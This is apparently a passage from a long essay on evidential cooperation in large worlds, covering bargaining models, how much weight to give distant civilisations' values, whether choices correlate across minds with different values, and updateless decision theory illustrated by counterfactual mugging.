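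Good weights may also stop looking good as the parties learn more. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a cake machine. Both machines will make the same flavour, strawberry or vanilla, but the agents don't yet know which. One agent values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to keep one cake or send 1.2 cakes to the other. If both flavours are equally likely, the best plan is to give every cake to whoever likes the flavour more. Each agent then expects 2.2 units, against 1.5 if both keep their own cake. But once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing by sticking to the plan. A civilisation that finds its region unusually suited to other people's aims would be similarly tempted to abandon a plan it had favoured earlier.

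Some goods also need a division of labour. An agent might want at least one copy of something to exist somewhere, and gain nothing from a second. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which each of twenty people can win a billion dollars by replying to a letter, but only if exactly five reply. If they all reason alike, a firm decision either way means that all of them reply or none do. Their best option is to each reply with a probability of one quarter, and even then exactly five reply only about 20 per cent of the time. ECL therefore works best for goods that remain valuable however many other civilisations provide them.

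### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein chooses the outcome first and then works out the weights. The starting point is the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without cooperation. Treutlein then suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the achievable outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If any party gained nothing, the product would be zero, so the solution ensures that every party gains whenever that is possible.

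In Treutlein's simplest example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Bob's aims have diminishing returns in each place, so *x* units spent on them by one person are worth √(2*x*) to him. If Alice spends *A* on her own aims and Bob spends *B* on hers, their totals are:

- Alice: *A* + *B*
- Bob: √(2(10 − *A*)) + √(2(5 − *B*))

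If both serve only themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is wasteful, because nobody is serving Bob's aims where Alice lives. If she diverted 0.02 units to them, Bob would gain √0.04, or 0.2. He has already put so much into his own aims that his last unit added only about 0.3.

The Nash solution maximises

(*A* + *B* − 10) × (√(2(10 − *A*)) + √(2(5 − *B*)) − √10)

Solving gives *A* as about 8.15 and *B* as about 3.15. Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's aims, and Bob spends 3.15 on hers. Alice's total rises 13 per cent to about 11.3, and Bob's rises 22 per cent to about 3.84. Each now spends 1.85 units on Bob's aims, so an extra unit from either would help him equally.

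Distant civilisations can't negotiate, so they would have to arrive at the Nash bargaining solution separately. Treutlein argues that they might, because it follows from several sets of simple axioms. In one set, no party could do better without another doing worse, and the result doesn't depend on the units used to measure the parties' values, the order in which the parties are listed, or the presence of options nobody would have chosen. The solution also emerges from models in which people take turns to make offers. Treutlein adds that it appears in over ten times as many papers as its main rival, but admits that Nash's fame may partly explain this. Its popularity among human economists is also only weak evidence about what aliens would find obvious.

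### Uncertainty about who is out there

Alice and Bob know everything about each other. In Treutlein's fuller model, each civilisation has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do, and it knows only its own. It uses its type to estimate how common the others are. When there are many civilisations, almost everything a civilisation cares about happens elsewhere, so it can practically ignore what it does for itself at home. Cooperation is then worthwhile for a given type when

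(sum over other types of: how common they are × what each gives us by cooperating) > (how common our own type is × what each of our own type gives up)

If we give up a unit to help strangers, civilisations that share our values probably do the same, and each of their sacrifices is also a loss by our values. Suppose every Healer and every Artist civilisation gives up 1 unit to provide 100 for the other side. The Healers gain only if they expect more than one Artist civilisation for every hundred Healer civilisations.

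Treutlein calculates how the gains shrink as each of two types comes to believe that the other is rarer. The result depends on how fast the returns to resources diminish. Under the square-root rule, quadrupling the resources spent on an aim doubles the value produced. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of resources adds a fixed amount of value. The logarithmic figures below assume a billion units of resources.

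| Share of others thought to be of the other type | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 41 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 9 per cent |

A civilisation that thinks only a tenth of the others differ from it has almost no reason to cooperate if it has square-root returns to resources. Cooperation is still worthwhile if the returns are logarithmic, because the civilisation can then give up 10 per cent of a vast stock of resources and lose very little of what it values. A civilisation that has already done most of what it wants in its own region is probably closer to the logarithmic case.

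### Which beliefs make cooperation stable?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own action while everyone else's stays the same. In Treutlein's model, the only Nash equilibrium is for every civilisation to serve itself. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which is a shared belief about how the players' actions are correlated. Under this belief, each action a player might take must be at least as good for that player as any alternative, given what each action indicates about the other players' actions.

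For example, suppose there are two equally common types of player. A player who cooperates gives 2 units to every player, including itself. A player who defects gives 3 units to each player of its own type, including itself, and nothing to the other type. Suppose also that everyone expects all players to make the same choice. With one other player, defecting is better. Cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 units, while defecting is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, because there is an even chance that the other player is of the same type. With ten others, cooperating is worth 2 + 20 = 22 and defecting is worth 3 + 15 = 18, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. A player who cooperates gives itself 1 unit less than if it defected, and this loss matters less as the number of players grows.

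Treutlein also proved that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as everyone serving only themselves. This shows that cooperation can be consistent with rational choice, but it rules out very little. The proof assumes the players believe their actions are linked, and no one has shown that distant civilisations should believe this. If the players believe their actions are independent, only the self-serving equilibrium remains.

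### What the model leaves open

The parties might plan simply to serve themselves if they reach no agreement, or they might plan to behave badly in order to get better terms. In one of Treutlein's examples, both players would get 3 units by serving themselves. If the bargain starts from their best threats instead, one gets 5.5 and the other only 2.75. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, where nobody can deliver one, but leaves the question open.

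Some parties may also do better in a smaller group. In a second example, three players would get 3 units each by serving themselves. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Under the Nash solution for all three, they get 4.33 each, while the third player gets 5.67 despite contributing nothing to the others. The first two would therefore do better to leave the third out, but Oesterheld warned against leaving players out because it suggests that others may leave us out.

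Cooperation can harm bystanders. In a third example, two players serving their own aims happen to benefit a third, who gets 15 units while they get 5 each. If the two cooperate on a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No agreement can give the third player at least 15 and the other two at least 8. If players serve their own aims when there is no agreement, any agreement that all three prefer to that outcome gives the first two a reason to break away and cooperate with each other. Treutlein proved that stable agreements exist under a different assumption about how outsiders behave, but some of them leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

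The model also assumes that all civilisations would start with the same beliefs about which types are common, that there are finitely many of them, and that we can say how their decisions depend on ours. Treutlein regards each of these as an open problem. The last is especially awkward, because other civilisations are trying to work out how their decisions depend on each other at the same time as we are. What we should believe about them may depend partly on how we decide to respond to them. Work on these questions may be slow because, according to CLR's *Overview*, ECL is not currently a research priority even at CLR, which published Oesterheld's paper.

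### How much more should a stranger count?

A civilisation could estimate roughly how much more weight ECL should lead it to give to strangers, even without agreeing on an exact compromise. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* derives a formula for this. Finnveden wanted to know how much it matters that AI systems with unintended values behave well towards distant civilisations, but the formula applies to anything that helps strangers in general.

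Suppose we can either benefit our own values by *x* units or benefit a randomly chosen civilisation's values by 1 unit. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the overlap between civilisation *i*'s values and ours. It is 1 if we value a benefit to their values as much as a benefit to our own, and 0 if we don't care about it at all. Let *f* be the average overlap. Without ECL, helping the random civilisation is worth *f* to us, so we should do it when *x* is less than *f*.

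Now let *c*<sub>i</sub> be our acausal influence on civilisation *i*, which is the probability that its choice follows ours. Finnveden assumes that the other civilisations face a similar choice with a similar *x*. If we benefit ourselves, each civilisation becomes more likely by *c*<sub>i</sub> to benefit itself, which is worth *x* × *v*<sub>i</sub> to us. If we help at random, each becomes more likely by *c*<sub>i</sub> to help at random, which is worth *f* to us. Writing Σ for a sum over all civilisations, the two options are worth:

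- benefit ourselves: *x* × Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>
- help at random: *f* × Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>

We should now help when *x* is less than *f* × Σ*c*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>. ECL therefore multiplies the weight we give a random civilisation by Σ*c*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>.

Two averages make this easier to interpret. Let *a* be our average influence on civilisations that share our values, counting each in proportion to its overlap *v*<sub>i</sub>. Let *b* be our average influence on those that do not, counting each in proportion to 1 − *v*<sub>i</sub>. With *N* civilisations, Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> equals *Nfa*, and Σ*c*<sub>i</sub> equals *Nfa* + *N*(1 − *f*)*b*. Dividing the second by the first gives

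multiplier = 1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*b*/*a*)

The number of civilisations cancels out, and so does the overall strength of our influence, since halving both *a* and *b* changes nothing. If nearly everything at stake is elsewhere, weak influence reduces the losses and gains from cooperating in the same proportion. The result depends on how our influence divides between civilisations that share our values and those that do not.

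Finnveden then tries some numbers, but calls them "pretty wild guesses" and later says that they were terrible. Civilisations that care only about their own region are left out, because they have no reason to take part. Finnveden gives a one-third chance to ending up with fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of the remaining civilisations would share them. Otherwise Finnveden expects to have complicated values, and to value benefits to others at about 10 per cent of benefits to those values. This gives

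*f* = (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.18

Finnveden admits to being "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and supposes that we have a third as much influence on those who do not share our values as on those who do. The multiplier is then 1 + (0.82/0.18) × 1/3, or about 2.5. Finnveden expects that more thought would give a figure between 1.5 and 10.

The result depends heavily on *b*/*a*. The last column below is *f* times the multiplier, which gives the total weight of a random civilisation's values relative to our own.

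| *b*/*a* | Multiplier, with *f* at 18 per cent | Total weight of a random civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 1 |

If *b*/*a* is close to zero, ECL makes almost no difference, however large the universe is. With *f* at 18 per cent, even the bottom of Finnveden's range requires *b*/*a* to be about 0.11. The top requires either a lower *f* or about twice as much influence on those who disagree with us as on those who agree.

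The average overlap matters too, but changing it moves the multiplier and strangers' total weight in opposite directions. With *b*/*a* at one third, lowering *f* from 18 to 5 per cent raises the multiplier from 2.5 to 7.3, mainly because we would have cared so little about strangers to begin with. Their total weight falls from 0.45 to 0.37. Raising *f* to 50 per cent lowers the multiplier to 1.3 but raises the total weight to 0.67.

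The total weight a civilisation should give a stranger's values is *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*b*/*a*). When *b* equals *a*, the weight is 1 whatever *f* is, so the civilisation should count a stranger's values as heavily as its own, much as Oesterheld recommends for cooperators. When *b* is zero, the weight is *f*, so it should care about strangers only as much as it already did. Finnveden's guess of one third for *b*/*a* puts the weight between these extremes, but nobody has measured the ratio, which depends on whether minds that want different things reason alike.

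## Are our choices correlated with those of minds that want different things?

Cooperation based on similarity is worthwhile only if a decision to help strangers is evidence of what minds with different values will do. If the Healers' decision to make art for the Artists is evidence only of what other Healers will do, then all the Healers relieve less suffering and get nothing in return, so they should go back to pursuing their own aims.

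Finnveden's multiplier for the weight of strangers' values therefore depends on *b*/*a*, our average influence on agents who do not share our values divided by our average influence on those who do. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect their choices to correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, someone could accept that acausal influence exists and that the universe is vast, and still have no reason to change what they do. DiGiovanni applies this argument to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

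Suppose, as an invented example, that with probability *m* a general argument determines whether agents help strangers, and it leads them all to the same choice, whatever they want. Otherwise, the Healers all decide for reasons specific to Healers, and the Artists for unrelated reasons of their own. In this example, a Healer's choice always matches other Healers' choices, but it raises the probability that an Artist makes the same choice by only *m*, so *b*/*a* is *m*.

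If Healers and Artists are equally common, exchanging 1 unit for 100 is worthwhile when *m* is above 1 per cent, while exchanging 1 unit for 3 requires *m* to be above a third. So even if DiGiovanni is right that correlation mostly follows values, some bargains could still be worthwhile if each side gains far more than it gives up. Whether they are depends on how much stronger the correlation is between minds that share values, and on how well each side knows what the other wants. If each gift has only a one-in-fifty chance of being something the recipient values, the expected return falls from 100 units to 2, and *m* has to exceed 50 per cent.

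### Does a shared way of reasoning need a shared origin?

The researcher Jim Buhler accepts evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) in theory but argues that it should not change anyone's priorities in practice. It would do so only if a person had counterparts with different values, could learn what those values are and how common each is, and had some idea how to promote them. Buhler thinks the second condition is not met.

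On Buhler's account, two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. These conditions are hard for humans to meet, because people respond differently to the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it. One person, Alice, might not be linked even to herself on another day. But Alice after lunch is surely more likely to be linked to Alice before lunch than to a distant stranger who happens to accept ECL. Buhler infers that linked decisions usually have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually relatives and rarely evolved separately. Since origins also shape values, most agents whose decisions are linked to Alice's will want roughly what she wants.

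The few who want something else would be no easier to help. Their choices would have become correlated with Alice's through some specific process, so their values need not resemble those of cooperators in general. She could try to simulate the possible processes, but small accidents would change the results, and simulations accurate enough to account for them could use more resources than the trade would gain her. Buhler made this argument in 2023, and has since said that parts of it needed more justification and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

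The comparison with animals is less persuasive for civilisations that have never been in contact. They have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them is convergence or coincidence, whether or not they want the same things. Alice's lunch shows that a near-copy is a better counterpart than a stranger, but not that a stranger who shares her values is a better counterpart than one who doesn't. An infinite universe would also contain near-copies of Earth where people with almost the same upbringing as Alice want something different.

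Less similar minds may matter more than near-copies. Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that a person's choice is the strongest evidence about what people in exactly the same position will choose, but weak evidence about a far larger group can add up to more influence.

However, agents cannot use all of this influence. Someone who gives to charity out of kindness may be correlated with kind people everywhere, but would have given without considering the correlation. ECL can change a decision only when the agent is thinking about acausal influence, and the counterparts that matter are those whose decisions also depend on such thinking. If two agents were alike until one of them adopted ECL, that agent cannot assume that the other still decides the same way.

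### Acts and policies

Civilisations with different values will usually also have different options. The Healers can found a society of artists, but the Artists have no reason to found a society for the Healers, so it is unclear which of their acts would count as the same. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL) notes that such asymmetries make it doubtful that the two face similar decisions at all.

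In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden responds by counting "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action. A civilisation can decide to be more inclined to help other value systems, and agents with quite different resources and aims can make an obviously analogous decision. Some supporters of ECL are most hopeful about a stronger version, in which an agent commits to serving the combined values of everyone it cooperates with. They think many agents would find this commitment natural, be able to make it, and face much the same choice about whether to do so.

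But a commitment has to control later choices. Suppose a Healer leader resolves to help other value systems, and ten years later has to decide whether to spend a large budget on art that no Healer wants. If the leader reconsiders the matter from scratch, the choice is evidence about others who face that kind of sacrifice, but not necessarily about everyone who once considered the general resolution. This is because the leader knows the resolution isn't producing the choice. The correlation that supported adopting the policy may therefore be absent when the leader has to carry out the policy.

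A person could try to keep the resolution by spending time among people with other values and gradually adopting them. This is risky when the argument for doing it is so uncertain, since the new values might outlast the person's belief in the argument. An ideal agent could arrange to recover its old values if it found a mistake, but people can't. The original problem also returns, because a decision to join a particular community depends on the details of one person's life and may have few counterparts elsewhere.

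This objection seems strong for individual humans, but it is weaker for an institution that can bind its successors or an AI system that can rewrite its own code. A superintelligence could probably keep a commitment if it wanted to, so DiGiovanni's doubts about superintelligences would need some other support.

### Reasoning and wanting

Oesterheld answers the basic worry by arguing that how an agent reasons is largely independent of what it wants. In the formula for evidential decision theory (EDT), for example, the agent's values appear only in V(*a*, *s*), the value of doing *a* when *s* holds. Changing what the agent values from art to the relief of suffering leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

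This shows that any way of reasoning can go with almost any aim. It doesn't show how often they go together, or that the same reasoning leads to the same decision. In Treutlein's model, civilisations gain less from cooperating the more common they think their own values are, so two perfect reasoners could reach opposite conclusions if one has common values and the other has rare ones. People may also examine an argument less critically when it suits their aims.

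Finnveden considers these questions for two groups of people who care about the very long term. One prioritises creating good futures, and the other prioritises preventing bad ones, especially those with a lot of suffering. If someone in the first group helps the second, is that stronger evidence that distant people in the first group will help the second, or that distant people in the second will help the first? If it is equally strong evidence for both, each group should be about as willing to serve the other's values as its own.

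The argument for ECL is almost identical for minds that share our values and minds that don't, and some members of each group have thought about it in similar ways. This is a reason to expect our choices to be equally correlated with those of both groups. However, people get most of their evidence about how others respond to such arguments by watching what others do. Their own decision is only one more observation, so it may tell them little about people in general. It may still tell them a good deal about a narrower class who think and feel as they do, and shared values may help to define that class.

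Finnveden leans towards thinking that his decisions are only modestly weaker evidence about people with other values than about people who share his, but he is unsure. Allowing for that uncertainty, he estimates that they provide at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with other values. If so, he should give those people's values at least 10 per cent of the weight he gives his own.

The figure of 10 per cent is a judgement and has not been measured, but even someone who thought the sceptics were probably right could reach it. An 80 per cent chance that *b* is zero and a 20 per cent chance that it is half of *a* give an expected value for *b* of 10 per cent of *a*. A figure well below that would require confidence that the general argument almost never decides the matter, and the reasons above do not seem to justify that much confidence about other humans.

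### Can two agents disagree about whether they are linked?

The researcher Martín Soto argues that there may be no fact that would settle the apparent disagreement between Finnveden and DiGiovanni. In a thought experiment, two artificial agents, Alice and Bob, can read each other's source code but can't work out in advance what either program will do. Alice notices that the programs have a similar structure and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably will too. Like an agent using functional decision theory, she may be supposing something logically impossible. Her belief resembles an answer to the question of whether Fermat's last theorem would still be true if the second decimal of π were 9. Nobody can calculate that answer, because the calculation would use the mathematics that the question changes.

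Agents get feedback about ordinary mathematics. If Alice wrongly guesses that a theorem is true, someone may refute it. But if she guesses what Bob would do if she cooperated, and then defects, nothing tests her guess. So two agents could become equally good at predicting every real fact while keeping different rules of thumb for hypotheticals that never happen.

Soto describes how differing rules of thumb could prevent cooperation. Alice considers binding herself to a cooperative rule, but her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she does nothing. Bob's rules of thumb suggest that he would have cooperated. Neither learns that they disagreed, and they could repeat the mistake indefinitely.

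Talking might not help. Suppose Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut". Bob learns only that her program produces this sentence. He must still judge what the program would do if he said the word, and his judgement may differ from hers. Cooperating at random now and then would provide the missing feedback, but it could also disrupt existing cooperation. Programs that cooperate by mathematical proof avoid some of these problems, but an agent deciding whether to become such a program must still predict the result using its rules of thumb.

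Civilisations on either side of a cosmic horizon are worse off than Alice and Bob because they can't talk to or experiment on each other. Soto leaves open how serious this problem is. Very capable minds might all settle on the same rules of thumb because those rules are the best for doing mathematics, in which case they would also agree about whether their choices are correlated. If they don't settle on the same rules, a civilisation could reasonably believe its choices are correlated with a partner's, while the partner reasonably believes they aren't and keeps its resources.

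Links can also run in one direction only. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's and Charlie's about Alice's, with no other links. If each helps the person who influences them, Alice helps Charlie and Bob helps Alice. Alice then has a reason to help Charlie, even though she influences only Bob, because her decision to take part is evidence that Bob will help her. A civilisation may therefore need to know which minds influence it as well as which it influences.

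### Harm from unknown links

In a large universe, a choice may also be correlated with the behaviour of minds so strange that nobody can say whether the correlation does good or harm. The Healers' generosity might be evidence that some unknown civilisation will do something the Healers would hate. If such effects could be large, the Healers don't know whether cooperating does more good than harm overall.

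Supporters of ECL reply that everyone has this problem. If acausal influence is real, a donation to help farm animals also has unknown acausal effects, whether or not the donor thinks about them. This reply is fair for anyone willing to treat unknown harms and benefits as equally likely, because they then cancel out for every option. It won't satisfy someone who thinks we know too little to justify any particular probabilities. ECL also requires a known local sacrifice, and there are many more ways to promote the wrong compromise than the right one. Buhler worries that people who attempt this kind of trade are more likely to hurt their own cause than to gain from it.

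Even if we could tell which acts are good only by ignoring acausal influence, that would be a poor reason to act as though it did not exist. Ordinary acts have chaotic effects over centuries, and the same reasoning would require us to assume that those do not exist either.

### Humans, aliens and artificial minds

The most promising partners are distant people who resemble the humans on Earth whose values differ from ours. When someone here helps a neighbour with different values, almost all the acausal benefit comes from what the choice indicates about how people like the neighbour will choose elsewhere. Finnveden notes that the neighbour's existence proves that evolved minds very like ours can hold those values, which makes a strong correlation between our choices and theirs more likely. The neighbour's presence also makes helping easier, because we can support people who hold those values,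 avoid conflict with them and ask them what they want.

Our choices are less correlated with those of aliens that evolved, and we know less about what they want. Natural selection may have given them minds somewhat like ours, and they too may have to decide how to use a large region of space. But we can only guess at their general preferences, such as for more space and for neighbours who avoid conflict. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave a random alien's values more than half the weight of our own.

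A weak correlation can still matter if it holds with many more minds. Finnveden describes someone whose idea of a good future is peculiarly human but whose concern about suffering is widely shared. If ten times as many agents share the concern as share the idea, but are on average only half as correlated with that person, ECL makes work against suffering five times as valuable as it would otherwise be. This use of ECL is more robust than guessing at exotic tastes, because the person already cares about suffering and can be fairly sure what preventing it involves.

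The third kind of partner is an artificial mind with goals very different from those its makers intended. Finnveden groups an AI that adopted its makers' goals with those makers, even if they are aliens. He considers the correlation between our choices and those of unintended minds the most speculative of the three, because such minds probably differ more from ours than evolved minds do, and the decisions they are likely to face probably differ more from ours too. Humans are deciding what kinds of AI to build and how far to trust them, whereas an AI that had taken control of its region would be deciding what to do with it. Some of these AIs may also care only about their own region, or have no interest in ECL.

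Training may weaken the link further. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an AI model that came to favour causal decision theory (CDT) more after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on prisoner's dilemmas in which a player faces its own double. The finding concerns one model in an artificial setting, and the size of the effect in more realistic settings remains to be tested. But it counts against the idea that any sufficiently clever mind will end up reasoning about its copies as supporters of ECL do. If a modest amount of training can move a model towards CDT, whether a distant AI's choices are correlated with ours may depend on accidents in how its makers trained it.

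Even here, Finnveden does not put the weight at zero, and would be surprised only if it exceeded half the weight of our own values. Given how little anyone knows about such minds, a figure near the bottom of that very wide range seems more reasonable than one near the top.

### What could settle the dispute?

Researchers could test part of the sceptics' case by giving groups of people with different values the same unfamiliar argument for helping strangers, and seeing whether their decisions depended more on their values or on how they had reasoned about earlier problems. If decisions mostly followed values, *b*/*a* would probably be low even among humans. If values made little difference, Finnveden's 10 per cent would look too cautious. However, a correlation across a population is not quite what an agent using EDT needs. According to the tickle defence, people who have already noticed their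 own inclinations may learn less about others from their final choice than the population figures suggest.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment on artificial minds. They could train some copies of a model to pursue different goals, train others to keep the same goal but reason differently, and compare how often pairs within each group made the same choice in dilemmas they had never seen. This would come close to measuring *b*/*a* for one family of models, but it would provide little evidence about aliens or about AI systems trained differently.

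The rest of the dispute is about whether an agent should regard itself as choosing a particular act or a general policy, and how much of its knowledge it should set aside when it chooses. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that looked best before the agent knew its situation. If that meant setting aside even the knowledge of its own values, a single choice would cover agents with every set of values, and *b* would equal *a*. But an agent that already has values needs a reason to ignore them, and it can't appeal to the benefits of cooperation, because whether it would receive those benefits is the point in dispute. A theory that evaluates acts one at a time, in all their detail, would push the ratio towards zero.

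With a good theory of impossible suppositions, we might be able to determine how likely Bob is to cooperate if Alice does, and so choose between these views. If Soto is right that no such theory is uniquely correct, two civilisations could agree on every fact of physics and mathematics and still disagree about *b*/*a*.

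## Can minds that may not exist be trading partners?

A civilisation that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy that looked best before it knew its situation, including which minds exist. It may therefore have reason to keep bargains with minds it knows do not exist.

### Four ways to be absent

Suppose the Healers are deciding whether to make art for the Artists. If the Artists exist beyond the horizon, they can gain or lose from the decision even though the Healers know nothing about them.

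The Healers may instead be unsure whether the Artists exist, which lowers the expected return from trade. The probability they assign describes their own knowledge. The Artists either exist and gain everything the Healers make for them, or don't exist, in which case nobody gains.

Now suppose the Healers evolved only because a comet hit their planet. If it had missed, the Artists would have evolved there instead. The Artists exist nowhere else, so there are no Artists to gain or lose anything, although they would have had something at stake if the comet had missed.

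Finally, the Artists might be merely conceivable. The Healers can describe them without contradiction but know of no event that could have produced them. Again nobody gains or loses, and the Healers also have no probability they could use to calculate what a bargain would once have been worth. Most of the argument is therefore about minds that had a real chance of existing but never existed.

### A coin that has already landed

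The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what anyone would do, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks the player for $100 and explains that it would have given the player $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that the player would hand over the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

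½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the player hears about the game only after the toss, when paying just loses $100.

At that point both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend refusing. Under CDT, handing over the money can't change how the coin fell. Under EDT, paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have rewarded the player on heads, but this gives the player no reason to pay, because they now assign heads a probability of zero. Before the toss, followers of both theories would have wanted to pay if the coin landed tails. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, calls this dynamic inconsistency. Setting an early alarm and then repeatedly pressing snooze is a similar inconsistency.

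Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The player had no chance to make a binding promise and will never meet Omega again. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, even CDT would seem to favour paying if the game were repeated, since paying could bring a reward in a later round. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every quantum branch, so there are hardly any real copies of the player for whom it landed heads.

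### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent that follows UDT pays. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which first set out the theory, imagines an AI that knows its own source code and thinks of the universe as a program that runs this code in various places. The AI works out how the whole program would turn out for each answer its code could give. In Nesov's game the answer matters in two places, because it determines whether the AI pays on tails and what Omega predicts on heads.

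McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a version that chooses a complete policy in advance. A policy *f* assigns an action to every input the agent might receive. Its value is

EU(*f*) = the sum over all histories *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

U(*E*) is how good a history *E* is by the agent's values, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before it considers any input. When an input *X* arrives, the agent does whatever that policy assigns to *X*. It never recalculates M after seeing *X*, so the history in which the coin landed heads keeps its probability of one half even after Omega reports tails.

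The agent still uses evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone removes one ball at a time while an AI predicts the colour. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball was red, 4/9 on the second, as ordinary updating would. The two approaches give different answers only when the agent's action in one situation affects how well it does in another, as happens when someone is predicting the agent.

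### Should the player pay?

The usual argument for paying, which appears in the comments on Nesov's post, starts with the case where the coin lands heads. Suppose Omega keeps the $10,000 because it predicted a refusal on tails. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

Another comment gives a more familiar version of the case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you would owe him the money. However, you will see Bob again, and he spent $100 on your behalf, while Omega spent nothing. People's sense that they owe Bob may depend on these differences.

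A symmetrical version of the game seems to favour payers more clearly, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the player $10,000 if they would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. But the two requests are so alike that paying one is strong evidence that the player would have paid the other, so a follower of EDT can pay without being updateless.

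One objection to paying is that the player simply throws away $100. Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* about someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. People who refuse are less likely to receive such demands, but this person has already received one. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might build an agent that refuses, but denies that this makes refusal rational. As in Newcomb's problem, who does better in Nesov's game depends on the comparison. Refusers do better by $100 if we compare only people for whom the coin landed tails, but payers do better by $4,950 on average if we include everyone who might have played.

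Another objection concerns which predictors one is likely to meet. A comment on Nesov's post describes "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is the better policy when

4,950 × (1 − *p*) > 10,000 × *p*

that is, when *p* is below about 33 per cent. Defenders of UDT reply that the player has just met Omega and has no reason to think No-mega exists. This is a fair reply for the player, but a civilisation that bargains with possible minds has met none of them, and has to guess how many would reward it and how many would do the opposite.

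*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) gives reasons why someone who does not already follow UDT might pay. They might have committed in advance to do whatever they would have wanted to promise, though this does not help someone who first hears of the game after the toss. They might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because that world is real. They might suspect that they are a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. Or they might reject every alternative to UDT, for instance because the alternatives depend on dubious rules for reasoning about one's own existence. The post finds this last reason the strongest, but notes that followers of UDT still have no agreed way to choose their starting probabilities.

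### Insurance that arrives too late

The comet puts the Healers in much the same position as the player. Suppose it had even odds of hitting, and whichever civilisation evolved would have a unit of effort worth 1 to its own aims or 100 to the other's. By the Healers' values, the two policies were worth this much before the comet came:

- each serves itself: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5
- each serves the other: ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50

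The second policy looks a hundred times better, by the Artists' values as well. Under it, each civilisation would in effect have insured its aims against the chance that it would never exist. But the comet hit, so if the Healers keep to the second policy, they give up a unit to make art for Artists who never lived.

Stuart Armstrong argues in a 2017 post on the Alignment Forum that no agent can take out such insurance in time. An agent that might meet Omega can profit by becoming one that pays, much as a follower of CDT can profit by committing early enough to take one box, so any reasonable agent will make that change early. But no agent can act before it exists. From its first moment, it knows that it exists and what its values are, so promising to serve the values it might have had instead can only leave it worse off.

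Armstrong compares the problem to arithmetic. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 is 323, and would have paid a reward if the product had been something else. The player may briefly not know the answer, and could commit to paying before working it out. Surely the player should do the multiplication first.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who wants to profit from the bargain, but it does not refute UDT. A civilisation that had followed UDT from the beginning would make the art and see no reason to regret it. Armstrong argues that a civilisation that did not start out following UDT has nothing to gain by switching to it, and humans did not start out that way. He adds that we therefore don't have to build agents that honour such deals.

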